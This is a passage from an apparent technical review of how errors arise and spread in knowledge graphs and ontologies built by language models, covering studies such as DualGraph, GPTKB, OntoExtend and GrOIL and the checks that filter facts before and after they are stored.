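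A name from ProtNLM is also hard to trace. Software that copies a label can record which protein it came from, but a trained model draws on millions of names. If curators correct one of those names, they have no list of the predictions that depended on it. Methods that look up similar proteins keep the link between a prediction and its source. In *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, a method that retrieved known proteins clearly outperformed language models fine-tuned to describe proteins, so traceable predictions need not be less accurate.

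## Audits of knowledge graphs and ontologies written by language models

Unlike software that copies protein labels, which rarely gains new evidence about the proteins, some language-model agents gather new evidence in every round and so have a chance to correct an early mistake before it spreads. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, DualGraph, which searches the web and writes long research reports. After each round of searches, a model extracts triples from the pages it has found and adds them to a knowledge graph. The program then looks for relations with little evidence and for missing links between nodes, and the model turns these gaps into new searches. A wrong triple can therefore misdirect later searches.

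Shi and colleagues examined all 6,014 triples that the agent extracted in the first round of 100 research tasks. They judged 2.4% to be anomalous:

| Fault | Share of all triples |
|---|---|
| Related to the source text but not stated in it | 1.48% |
| No basis in the source text | 0.65% |
| Direction or meaning distorted | 0.27% |

The agent ran a search because of an anomalous triple and then corrected it in only seven cases (0.12% of the total). In one task, it recorded that the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people, which reversed cause and effect. After finding new evidence in its next searches, it changed the relation to "results from".

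A wrong triple in DualGraph has a limited effect on later steps. It can shape a query, but the answer comes from web pages, which the mistake doesn't change. The agent also reserves about a quarter of the search ideas it takes from the graph for existing relations with little evidence, which makes it more likely to recheck a doubtful triple. It writes the final report from passages saved from the web pages, not from the triples, although the model's input may include the graph when it revises the report's outline. In the experiments with invented companies, by contrast, the agent's own answers were the only new records.

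The figure of seven offers limited reassurance. It means that about 5% of the anomalous triples prompted a search, but Shi and colleagues don't give the rate for correct triples, which may be just as low. The count also covers only the first round, while runs lasted 3.2 rounds on average. A triple counts as correct if it matches the text it came from, even if it repeats a false claim from a web page.

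Other work also finds that models seldom invent content when they extract triples from a document. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen and colleagues had seven models build graphs from 17 papers on children's mental well-being. Most models averaged about 4 out of 5 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and human experts agreed with 80% to 84% of its verdicts. The models worked in three stages: extracting triples, splitting compound entities and finding broader concepts. For a fair comparison, every model began the second stage with the same entities, so the scores for that stage don't include the effects of a model's own extraction mistakes.

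### How extraction errors change a graph's shape

A graph can have the wrong overall shape even when few of its triples are wrong. Cai and O'Connor (2025) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, using social registers, old books that list prominent people and their clubs. The books covered Denver, 13 southern US states and Rhodesia, and each came with a correct graph of people and clubs. They used four text-recognition programs and seven language models to produce 28 versions of each graph, then compared these with the correct one.

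They then simulated errors at the same precision and recall. One simulation removed and added links at random, as many earlier studies had done, and another replaced some names with misspelled ones. The table shows the average bias in each measure. The "best" graphs have an F1 of at least 0.92, and the "worst" have an F1 between 0.40 and 0.76.

| Measure | Real errors, best graphs | Real errors, worst graphs | Random errors, worst graphs | Misspellings, worst graphs |
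|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of separate fragments | +47% | +270% | +4% | +1,539% |
| Number of communities | +13% | +134% | −17% | +699% |
| Density (share of possible links present) | −5% | −35% | +25% | −66% |
| Share of nodes in the largest fragment | −2% | −17% | +8% | −42% |
| Average path length in the largest fragment | +1% | +11% | −5% | +18% |

Real errors made the graphs look larger and more loosely connected than they were, and the bias grew as extraction got worse. Random errors moved most of these measures in the opposite direction. The simulated misspellings produced bias in the same direction as the real errors but exaggerated its size. Cai and O'Connor report that the exaggeration was more than fourfold for every measure, but in the worst graphs it was only about twofold for density.

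This happens because real errors often create new nodes. Cai and O'Connor inspected 280 false links from each of three datasets and found that 96% of those from Denver, 72% from Rhodesia and 51% from Tennessee introduced a node that was not in the correct graph. Most of the Denver errors were small misspellings, which split one person or club into two nodes.

A few such errors can have a large effect. Suppose 100 suppliers and 20 public buyers share 300 of 2,000 possible links, a density of 15%. If ten of those links each contain a different misspelling of a buyer's name, the graph has 30 buyers and 3,000 possible links, and density falls to 10%. Moving the same ten links to other existing buyers would leave density at 15%. In the random simulation, density rose because the false links the extractors added usually outnumbered the true ones they missed.

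Duplicate concepts can affect an agent's later work when it uses the structure of its graph to decide what to do next. DualGraph groups its nodes into communities and looks for missing links between them. If one concept is stored under two names, DualGraph may detect a gap between them and run searches to try to fill it. It merges nodes with similar meanings, which should remove many of these duplicates but could also combine distinct concepts.

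Cai and O'Connor found that once F1 exceeded 0.92, the average error was below 8% for most measures, with the number of fragments the main exception. Good extraction therefore largely solves the problem. The language models they used are now old, and newer ones probably produce more graphs above that F1 score. Their graphs had only one kind of relation, and the direction of the bias may differ in graphs with many.

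### GPTKB: a knowledge base drawn from a model's own answers

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini's answers, without using any documents. They first asked the model for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model returned triples, then picked out the named entities among their objects, such as MIT. Each entity became the subject of a new query, and the process repeated for ten layers.

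The run took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. It queried the model about 5.8 million entities, got facts about 2.9 million of them, and stored 101 million triples. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later built a knowledge base of similar size from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 entities and 1,000 triples, ran a web search for each, and had a second model compare the results with the claim. They confirmed 74% of entities, found 9% plausible and could not verify 17%. The search results confirmed 31% of triples and contradicted 7%. Another 61% were plausible but unconfirmed, so the true error rate could be well above 7%.

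Accuracy declined with distance from the starting point:

| Measure | First five layers | All ten layers | Tenth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities confirmed by web search | 80% | 74% | about 70% |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 78% | 37% | just over 20% |
| Triples confirmed by web search | 38% | 31% | not given |

This resembles NELL's decline and is just as hard to interpret. Errors may have led to more errors, or the later layers may contain more obscure entities, about which the model knows less. The middle row suggests that obscurity is the main cause. The share of entities found in Wikidata fell by more than half, while the share that a web search could confirm fell by only about ten percentage points. If compounding were strong, accuracy should probably have fallen further over ten layers.

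The design also left few ways for an error to affect later answers. Each query named an entity but didn't include the facts already stored about it, so a false statement about MIT couldn't influence the next answer about MIT. An error could spread only if it introduced a nonexistent or unsuitable entity that became the subject of a later query. The model returned no facts for half the entities it was asked about, which ended those branches.

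Some branches of the search did continue at length, as the model invented characters in numbered series, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and kept attaching new numbers to real names. An entity in GPTKB has 35 triples on average, so one invented name can add dozens of false statements even if it leads to no further names. In early trials, the search also showed semantic drift, moving into translations and facts about language. Hu and colleagues stopped this by having the model filter out anything that wasn't a named entity.

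*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o-mini knowledge base came from a single run in one language with one starting entity. Another run might have taken different branches. When Hu and colleagues repeated the query about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers contained about 21 triples each and 32 contained about 38 each.

### Matching entities while the store grows

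The first GPTKB treated identical names as the same entity, so it could merge the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a second version that identifies which entity a name refers to as soon as the name appears. This version contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities and took 70 days to build.

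When a triple names an entity, the program retrieves the five stored entities with the most similar names. A model receives the triple and the candidates' names and descriptions, and chooses a match, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it chooses a match, the new name becomes an alias of the stored entity. If it chooses none, it writes a short description based on the triple. The program then compares this description with those of stored entities that have exactly the same name, and creates a new entity if none matches.

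This version can separate the film from the city, but it gives accepted decisions more influence than the first version did. A false alias stays attached to the wrong entity and makes later searches more likely to return that entity. The program also includes an entity's description in the prompt whenever it asks for facts about the entity or considers it as a match. If the original triple was false, the description may be false too, and could then mislead the model about the entity.

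The program also saves money by storing its decisions and reusing them. Once the same relation and name have occurred together more than 50 times and always led to the same entity, it reuses that entity without calling the model. It has no such threshold for classes and relations, and reuses the first decision about a name every time. A wrong early match between two class names would therefore apply to every later use of that name.

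Hu and colleagues checked a sample of 100 for each of three kinds of decision:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Joined a name to an entity with the same name | 98 of 100 |
| Joined a name to an entity with a different main name | 91 of 100 |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100 of 100 |

The most worrying figure is the 9% rate of false merges in the second row, although a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%. The samples come from the finished knowledge base, so they can't show whether early false merges made later ones more likely. It should be possible to check this in the system's own records. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a web interface for inspecting the system's matching decisions.

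### One wrong statement about a class

Errors about classes can affect far more statements than errors about single entities. To arrange the classes of the first GPTKB in a hierarchy, Hu and colleagues had the model propose a few broad classes and then insert the others, starting with the most general. For each class, the model starts at the top and repeatedly chooses which branch the class belongs to, until none fits. If it puts a general class on the wrong branch, any narrower class it later places under it is on the wrong branch too.

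A second model judged 64% of the links between a class and its parent class to be correct. Many entities are several links below the top of the hierarchy. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 17% (0.64⁴) of four-link chains would be entirely correct.

The number of entities a wrong link affects depends on where the link is in the hierarchy. About 56,000 entities in GPTKB belong to the class "company". If the hierarchy wrongly placed "company" under "place", a reasoning program would conclude that all 56,000 are places. A false class membership can do similar damage, as with the 100 inherited requirements in the mathematical example, but only to one entity.

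Suppose the ontology also has a rule that nothing can be both an organisation and a place. If each company is also listed as an organisation, a check would report 56,000 violations, all with the same cause, so the number of violations would greatly overstate the number of mistakes. Correcting the company entries one by one wouldn't help, because the reasoning program would draw the same false conclusion the next time it ran.

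### Adding classes to an ontology

An ontology can also grow as new documents or requirements arrive. *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) divides learning an ontology from text into three tasks. Term typing assigns a term to a class, such as "bilge pump" to "pump". Taxonomy discovery finds which classes are kinds of other classes. The third task finds other relations between classes, such as the one between "supplier" and "product".

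The LLMs4OL challenge uses these tasks to compare systems. For the 2026 edition, Mishra, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, entered a pipeline based on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. It built ontologies from raw text and also extended partial ontologies, for which the organisers supplied a list of permitted terms and classes. Its F1 scores were:

| Task | From raw text | Extending a partial ontology |
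|---|---|---|
| Term typing | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Taxonomy discovery | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Other relations | 0 | 0 |

Much of the gap comes from wording. When different words with the same meaning counted as matches, a separate score for the whole graph rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on raw text, but only from 0.85 to 0.87 for extensions. The supplied list therefore helps prevent false splits between classes. The zeros occurred because the prompt allowed only six relations, such as "is-a" and "part of", and none of the kind this task scores.

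Mishra and colleagues warn that early errors in terms and classes spread to later tasks, but their results don't show whether this happens. The model wrote every kind of triple in one pass, so the scores show only which kinds were difficult.

*OntoExtend* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026) starts each addition from a competency question, a plain-language question that the ontology should be able to answer. The program retrieves the 20 most relevant classes and relations from the existing ontology, and a model writes whatever is missing. A validator checks the syntax and a few modelling conventions. The program then removes exact duplicates and appends the rest to the ontology.

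Lippolis and colleagues tested language models' additions to two ontologies, one from an EU project on the circular economy and one from the engineering company Bosch. They deleted classes that people had written and wrote 39 questions about the missing content. After the additions, all the questions could be answered from the ontologies, and an automated scan found only minor new faults. Fewer than 2% of the new elements were unnecessary.

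The three ontology engineers who reviewed the EU additions were less impressed, rating their completeness at about 3 out of 5, which meant that 11% to 25% of an addition needed changing. They found new classes with no link to the existing ontology, existing classes that the model had defined again, and incorrect restrictions. Three other engineers gave the Bosch additions about 4.5.

Lippolis and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. Experts at Bosch had already made the main modelling decisions, whereas the EU questions left those decisions to the model. A pipeline without human review is closer to the EU case, and its automatic checks would have let through most of the faults that the engineers found.

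OntoExtend can also add each new piece to its search index, so that later additions build on it. Lippolis and colleagues switched this off to judge each addition separately. That is sensible for their purpose, but it also keeps one bad addition from affecting the next. Their results therefore cover only a model that always works from an ontology written by people.

*GrOIL* (Mridul, Talukder and Seneviratne, 2026) limits the model to narrower decisions. Its pipeline turns insurance contracts into graphs and collects candidate classes from the entities' types and roles. It discards rare candidates and groups those with similar wording, so that "policy owner" and "owner of the policy" become one class. The model names each group and chooses its parent from a fixed list of classes. If these choices form a loop, such as "amount" being a kind of "monetary value" and "monetary value" a kind of "amount",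 the model chooses which link to drop.

The pipeline marks decisions in which the model has little confidence. It holds back doubtful choices about which classes a relation connects until a person has inspected them, but adds other doubtful terms to the ontology with a label. Without a reviewer, the choices held back would never enter the ontology, and the labeled terms would stay in it unexamined.

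Mridul and colleagues used the resulting ontology to decide whether ten insurance contracts covered various events. It was right in 501 of 580 cases (86%), close to the 88% Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved by reading the contracts directly. An ontology that people built for the benchmark scored 100% by construction.

Mridul and colleagues also counted classes and relations as the pipeline processed 100 contracts. The count rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as the ontology approaching a stable vocabulary. But the count doesn't measure errors, and its growth would also slow if the pipeline were wrongly folding new concepts into old classes. Growth may also have slowed sooner because language models had written the contracts using ten earlier ones as examples.

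When new contracts arrive, GrOIL runs again on the whole collection, so an error from an earlier run doesn't carry over, although the pipeline may repeat it. Within a run, each stage relies on the one before, so if the pipeline groups policy owners with insured people, every later decision about relations and parent classes applies to the mixed class.

*OntoLearner* (2026) tested 12 language models across 180 ontologies and found that failures increased with the complexity of the ontology, not with the size of the model. This result compares different ontologies, but if the same holds for a single ontology as it grows, later additions will contain more errors than early ones even if every early addition was correct. Auditors could mistake this increase for compounding.

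### Evidence from later rounds

Few studies follow a language model's graph or ontology through many rounds and count the errors in each. Such counts are the most direct evidence on whether errors compound. GPTKB comes closest because it reports accuracy by layer, but it has no control run.

An error rate from the first round is a poor guide to later ones. In the earlier formula, the share of wrong statements settles at *e*/(1 − *b*), where *e* is the error rate with a clean store and *b* is the strength of the feedback. DualGraph's 2.4% estimates *e*, since its graph was empty when the first round began. The wrong share would stay at 2.4% with no feedback but eventually reach 24% if *b* were 0.9, and the first round would look the same in both cases. Fresh evidence from the web probably keeps *b* low in DualGraph, but nobody has measured *b*.

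A better test would be to run two copies of a pipeline on the same material and remove the errors from one copy after each round. If the uncorrected copy made more new errors, feedback would be the likely cause. For a system like GPTKB, researchers could also compare how many false statements result from entities named in false triples and from equally obscure entities named in true ones.

Neither test needs a huge budget, since the first GPTKB cost only $3,500. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) released a tool that builds smaller knowledge bases of this kind on any topic. Users can choose the starting entity, the prompts and a separate model for each step, and can audit every matching decision. A researcher could therefore change one setting at a time and trace the effects.

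## Tests of checks made before a fact is accepted

An admission check can stop a false statement before it affects any later decision, which matters most when feedback is strong. In the earlier illustration, an error rate of 2% on a clean store and a feedback strength of 0.9 made the store 20% wrong. If a check passes every true statement but only half of the false ones, the wrong share settles at about 1.9% instead, because the check halves both the feedback and the original error rate. The check's effect on the wrong share depends only on the ratio of its two pass rates, so a check that passes 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones would keep the store just as clean, although the store would grow more slowly.

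This result assumes that the check catches errors caused by the store as easily as it catches new ones. For that, it needs information that the store's errors haven't affected. The checks that researchers have tested get this information from different places:

| Check | What it needs from outside the loop |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the store | Nothing |
| Threshold on the matcher's score | Records with known answers |
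| Review by a second model | A model that makes different mistakes |
| Formal constraints | Rules that fit the data |
| Source grounding | The text that the statement came from |

### Agreement with the store

The simplest check accepts a new statement only if it agrees with the majority of what the store already holds. Chen and colleagues added this check to their experiment with invented companies, in which most stores ended up either nearly all true or nearly all false. They predicted that it would neither harm stores that started mostly true nor help those that started mostly false, and both predictions held for all five models. With the check, the false share in the mostly false stores reached 0.993 for every model, which in a store of 160 records leaves about one true record, the one it started with.

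Suppose nine records in a store give a company's revenue as 28.36 million and one gives the true figure, 28.35 million. Without the gate, some runs recovered from such a start once a correct answer had entered the store. With the gate, the program compares each new answer with the false majority, so it rejects correct answers and admits more records of 28.36, which enlarge the majority. Differences between the models also disappear, because the gate discards the correct answers that some models gave more often than others.

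Chen and colleagues don't extend this result to more elaborate gates. One gate they cite uses five criteria, including factual confidence, novelty and recency. Another stores different kinds of memory separately, so a new record has to agree with a different set of existing records.

A knowledge base applies the same test whenever it rejects a new value for conflicting with a stored one. If the store wrongly places Ardwen Marine in Leeds, it will reject every notice that correctly gives Hull, and those rejections would look like caught errors in the log.

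### A threshold set on labelled records

A matcher's score can also serve as an admission check. Han and colleagues tested this on their stream of 2,572 easily confused supplier records, divided into 80 blocks. For each new record, the program scored the three most similar clusters, using the probability that the model gave to the answer "yes" as the score. It added the record to the highest-scoring cluster if the score passed a threshold, and otherwise started a new cluster.

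These models accept candidates more readily as a cluster grows, so a "yes" probability of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance of a match, and that reason for using 0.5 as the threshold doesn't hold. Raising the threshold to 0.99 may not help. In clusters of eight or more records, Qwen2.5-32B gave a "yes" probability of at least 0.9999 in 90% of its decisions and in 83% of its wrong ones. Many of these probabilities round to exactly 1, so a program has to set its threshold on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the "yes" and "no" probabilities, to separate them.

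To choose a threshold, Han and colleagues first measured the precision of a cautious rule, meaning the share of its matches that were right. This rule showed the model only the first record of each cluster. They then showed the model the whole cluster and tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.999 on 64 of the blocks. Among the thresholds at least as precise as the cautious rule, they picked the one with the highest recall. They tested it on the other 16 blocks, then repeated the procedure with different splits.

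For five of the six models, this precision-matched threshold raised recall to between 1.3 and 2.1 times that of the cautious rule, with no detectable loss of precision. Recall did not improve for the sixth, Qwen3-32B. The test could have missed a real loss of precision, with upper limits of 1.2 to 10.3 percentage points depending on the model. The target precision was also modest, at 0.70 to 0.89, so up to three in ten of the pairs the cautious rule accepted were wrong. A pipeline at risk of compounding errors could set a higher precision target and accept lower recall.

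A single threshold worked as well as a separate one for each cluster size, even though cluster size affects the score considerably. The method used 2.2 to 2.5 model calls per record, compared with 2.8 to 9.4 for judging each member of a cluster separately.

The procedure used about 2,000 records with known answers, drawn from the same stream as the test records. The answers came from registry numbers, and other pipelines could get theirs the same way if some of their records carry an identifier. However, records with identifiers may also be more complete and easier to match, so a threshold set on them could be too lenient for the rest.

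### Review by a second model

The Computer Science Knowledge Graph contains 41 million statements, such as (text classification, includes, text processing), that a program extracted from 6.7 million papers. Its pipeline already has two checks. The first treats a statement as reliable if it came from at least five papers. It trains a small language model to distinguish reliable statements from deliberately corrupted ones, then uses that model to judge the remaining statements. The second rejects statements whose entities have the wrong types for the relation. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues report in *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop* that the two checks together raise precision from 54% to 75% and lower recall from 95% to 79%.

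Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, tested whether larger models, people or both could improve on this. They used 3,600 triples that three senior researchers had labelled. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024, judged the triples in batches of 100 without seeing the source papers. Each model judged every batch three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows some of the arrangements:

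| Added to the existing pipeline | Precision | Recall | F1 | Triples reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-4o makes the final decision on every accepted triple | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 |
| Claude decides on triples from fewer than five papers | 74% | 87% | 80% | 0 |
| As above, but a person decides when Claude and the pipeline disagree | 78% | 86% | 82% | 444 |
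| A person makes the final decision on every accepted triple | 93% | 71% | 81% | 1,800 |

Adding GPT-4o as a final check raised precision by 12 percentage points but lowered F1 by 5. For every 100 true triples in the sample, the existing pipeline accepted 79, along with about 26 false ones. With GPT-4o added, it accepted 62 true triples and 9 false ones, so the check removed about as many true triples as false ones.

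That counts as a loss under F1, but it may be worthwhile for a store that uses its own contents to add more facts, because a rejected fact can return in another document, while an accepted error can cause more errors. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the false triples that reached it and 78% of the true ones. The ratio of these rates, 0.45, is slightly better than the 0.5 of the imaginary check at the start of this section. The test judged a fixed set of triples once, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last in a running loop.

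GPT-4o was a poor replacement for the pipeline's own checks, with a precision of only 70% when it judged all 3,600 triples alone. Combining GPT-4o with these checks probably worked better because they use different information: the number of papers behind a statement, the types of its entities, and what a large model has learned about the field.

The best F1 came from asking a person to decide only when the automatic checks disagreed, which happened for 12% of the triples. This figure is somewhat inflated because the person's decision was simulated by picking one of the three original labels at random, and those labels had also determined the right answer. In a test on a subset of 600 triples with four doctoral researchers as the reviewers, F1 rose from 75% to 79%. Letting Claude decide alone also gave 79%, so the human decisions didn't measurably improve F1 over Claude's.

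The gain in F1 was almost entirely in recall. Claude restored true triples that the first check had wrongly rejected, but precision on the subset rose only from 73% to 74%. A higher F1 therefore doesn't mean that fewer errors enter the store.

### Mistakes that models share

A second model that checks proposed statements can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Suppose 10% of proposed statements are false. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's and it misses one false statement in ten, the false statements it accepts amount to 1% of all proposals. If it shares half of the first model's mistakes, the figure is over 5%.

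*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Upgrading the reviewer can therefore reduce its mistakes overall but leave many of those it shares with the extractor.

On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement among models can therefore flag a doubtful statement even when the vote is wrong. A pipeline without human reviewers could hold back such statements until it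 finds more evidence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But this also applies to people, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

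None of these studies tested models on triples from a knowledge base, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Using a reviewer model from another developer is a sensible precaution, but giving the reviewer different evidence should help more when both models would otherwise guess from the same ambiguous name.

### Repairing a graph until it satisfies the rules

A program can check formal constraints without relying on a model's judgement. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is a web standard for writing rules that a graph must satisfy, for example that every company has exactly one registered town. A validator checks the graph against the rules and lists every violation.

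Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026), in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*, use a validator's list of violations to repair a graph of machine-learning models that predict how atoms interact. One language model extracts the facts from papers and data files. A second receives the graph, the original sources and the list of violations, and tries to correct the graph. The program then reruns the validator, and the cycle repeats until no violations remain. The finished graph covers 49 model versions from 31 families.

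In the first draft of the entry for a model called AlchemBERT, the record of its initial training listed no dataset, which broke a rule requiring at least one. The repair model added a dataset called mp_2022, and the validator accepted the entry. The validator would also have accepted OMat24, another dataset in the graph, even if AlchemBERT's developers hadn't used it. Similarly, (Ardwen Marine, registered in, Leeds) satisfies a rule that a company must have one registered town, although the company is in Hull.

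A rule that requires a value could encourage errors. If the source doesn't name the dataset, the model can end the cycle by guessing, unless the rule also allows "unknown". Giving the repair model the original sources should reduce this risk. Beer and colleagues say that satisfying the rules doesn't guarantee that a graph is correct. They didn't measure its accuracy because building a correct version by hand for comparison would have taken too long.

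### Which errors an ontology can detect

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* measured both the errors that ontology checks detect and the correct answers they flag by mistake. It tested queries that agents wrote to answer questions from a graph, but many of the same rules apply to facts entering a store. For example, if an ontology allows only people to have birth dates and no city to be a person, a program can reject either a query for a city's birth date or a triple that gives one.

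The main tests used part of UniProt, the protein database, and compared three kinds of ontology. UniProt's own curators wrote the first. A program derived the second from the data, allowing any pattern that occurred at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third from a summary of the data with the names masked, so that it couldn't simply recall UniProt's published ontology. The researchers put faults into correct queries and counted how many each ontology flagged:

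| Type of query | Curated | Data-derived | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invented identifier | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Swaps an item for one of a different type | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swaps an item for another of the same type | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Has a changed meaning, such as maximum for minimum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct query, flagged by mistake | 15.0% | 9.7% | 1.2–1.3% |

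Most of the faults that the ontologies caught were easy to find without them. Checking whether a query returned no results caught 79% of all the faults, with no false alarms. The third row matters most for entity resolution, because these checks miss nearly all swaps of one item for another of the same type. Ardwen Marine and Ardwen Medical are both companies, so attaching a notice to the wrong one is such a swap.

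Agents' real mistakes were harder to detect than the planted ones. The curated ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, barely better than flagging at random. The data-derived ontology flagged 8.2% of the wrong answers and 3.5% of the correct ones, and the model-written ontologies flagged 5.0% and 1.8%. Most of the missed errors that two annotators classified the same way were queries that followed the wrong path through the graph or used the wrong filter.

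Many of the curated ontology's false alarms came from gaps in the ontology. Two annotators agreed on the cause of 28 false alarms, and 17 of those involved a term that the data used but the ontology didn't declare. The ontology also contradicted the data in places, such as by requiring decimal values for a property whose 139 stored values were all whole numbers. If such a rule were used to check facts before accepting them, it would keep correct facts out indefinitely.

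Model-written ontologies varied widely in the share of correct queries they flagged. Of three that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary with the real names, one flagged 1.2% and another 29.4%. Ontologies that two open models wrote flagged about 60% on average. A pipeline that writes its own ontology should therefore test each draft on statements known to be correct before using it to reject anything.

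The data-derived ontology did fairly well here, but UniProt's curators had reviewed the data behind it. In a store that an agent fills by itself, five similar errors would be enough for the check to accept a wrong pattern. The check would then be another test of whether new facts agree with those already stored.

A language model that read the question, the query and the results was better at detecting changes of meaning, and caught all 41 it judged. Its flags on real answers were also right more often than random flags. But when agents tried again after a flag, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. It might be better to hold back a flagged statement than to ask the agent for another version.

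### Checking a statement against its source

Source grounding asks whether the text supports a statement. This check doesn't consult the store, so earlier errors in the store can't influence it. Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, give a small language model three different prompts for extracting triples, then apply three filters in turn. A triple enters the graph as soon as it passes one of them:

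1. At least two of the prompts produced the triple, and its subject and object both closely match words in the text.
2. The model quoted a passage as evidence, and the passage scores at least 0.9 for support.
3. The subject and object match the text loosely, with more weight on the subject.

The second filter's score adds 0.40 if the subject, relation and object all appear in the quoted passage, 0.25 for the subject, 0.25 for the object, and up to 0.10 for a short passage. A passage that contains all three scores at least 0.90 and passes, while one missing any of them scores at most 0.60. The filter therefore tests only whether the three expressions occur in the quotation, in any order. It would accept the sentence "Ardwen Marine supplies the harbour authority" as support for the reverse triple, in which the harbour authority supplies Ardwen Marine.

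Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect of the filters on two collections of short sentences with known triples:

| Measure | DBpedia-WebNLG, no filters | With filters | Wikidata-TekGen, no filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relations found in the ontology | 92% | 98% | 83% | 91% |
| Objects without support in the text | 18% | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| Subjects without support in the text | 9% | 12% | 10% | 17% |

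The filters improved every measure except the share of triples with unsupported subjects, which rose. Since the version without filters keeps every triple, the share can have risen only because the filters removed proportionally more triples with supported subjects. Tiwari and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the third filter, which they say keeps triples that the system would otherwise discard. The measure can also count a correct subject as unsupported when the model picks a closely related class, such as "album" for "musical work".

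The gain in F1 also depends on what the filters are compared with. Two of the prompts without any filter scored 0.68 on the first collection, and one prompt alone scored 0.54 on the second. Much of the filters' benefit therefore came from removing noise that the remaining prompts had added. Agreement between prompts is limited evidence, because all three use versions of the same model and may share its mistakes. Requiring the names to appear in the text helps guard against this.

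A grounding check tests whether the source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true. From a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth and work, a model might produce (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss). This is true, but a strict check should reject it because the sentence doesn't mention it. The check would accept a false claim printed in the source. It would also accept a correct extraction attached to the wrong entity. For example, "Ardwen Ltd" and "hoses" both appear in notice 2, so the fact would pass whichever Ardwen the matcher chooses.

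## Tests of audits, provenance and repair after a fact is accepted

Some errors will pass any admission check, so a pipeline also needs ways to dilute, find and undo the errors already in its store.

### Verified entries help most when they come early

Adding records known to be true can dilute errors. Chen and colleagues used their invented companies to test whether the timing of these additions matters. Each store again began with nine false records and one true one and ran for 150 steps. The program wrote the true figure instead of the model's answer at 15 of those steps, which were either the first 15, 15 at even intervals or the last 15. Every store received the same number of verified records, so a rule based only on their share of the store would predict no difference between the schedules.

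Adding one true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1), which is a large cut in a small store and a tiny one in a large store. Fifteen true records at the start multiply it by

10/11 × 11/12 × … × 24/25 = 10/25 = 0.4.

The store then holds nine false records out of 25, so the false share has fallen from 90% to 36% before the model answers any questions. Adding the same 15 records at the end of the run multiplies the false share by only 145/160, or 0.91. Chen and colleagues compare the schedules by log-dilution, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the verified records alone shrink the false share.

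| When the verified records arrive | Log-dilution | Cut in the false share | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 0.28 | 24% | 33% |
| Last | 0.10 | 9% | 40% |
| Never | 0 | 0% | 47% |

The percentages in the last column are rough, because each comes from 15 runs on three topics. In the larger sample of 44 topics, 79% of runs without verified records ended mostly false. The three schedules ranked in the same order there, with 220 runs each. However, log-dilution doesn't predict the size of the effect. Log-dilution is about nine times as large for the first schedule as for the last, but the early records prevented only about four times as many bad outcomes.

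Adding more records late didn't make up for the delay. With 45 verified records instead of 15, 7% of runs ended mostly false when the records came first. When they came last, 47% did, the same as with no verified records.

Each of these stores held only one fact. In a knowledge base, a verified entry about one company does not dilute false entries about another, so "early" presumably means early in the record of each company or class. A builder with access to a company register could import the register's entry for a company when the name first appears, before the pipeline links any notices to it.

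### Rechecking clusters with the same matcher

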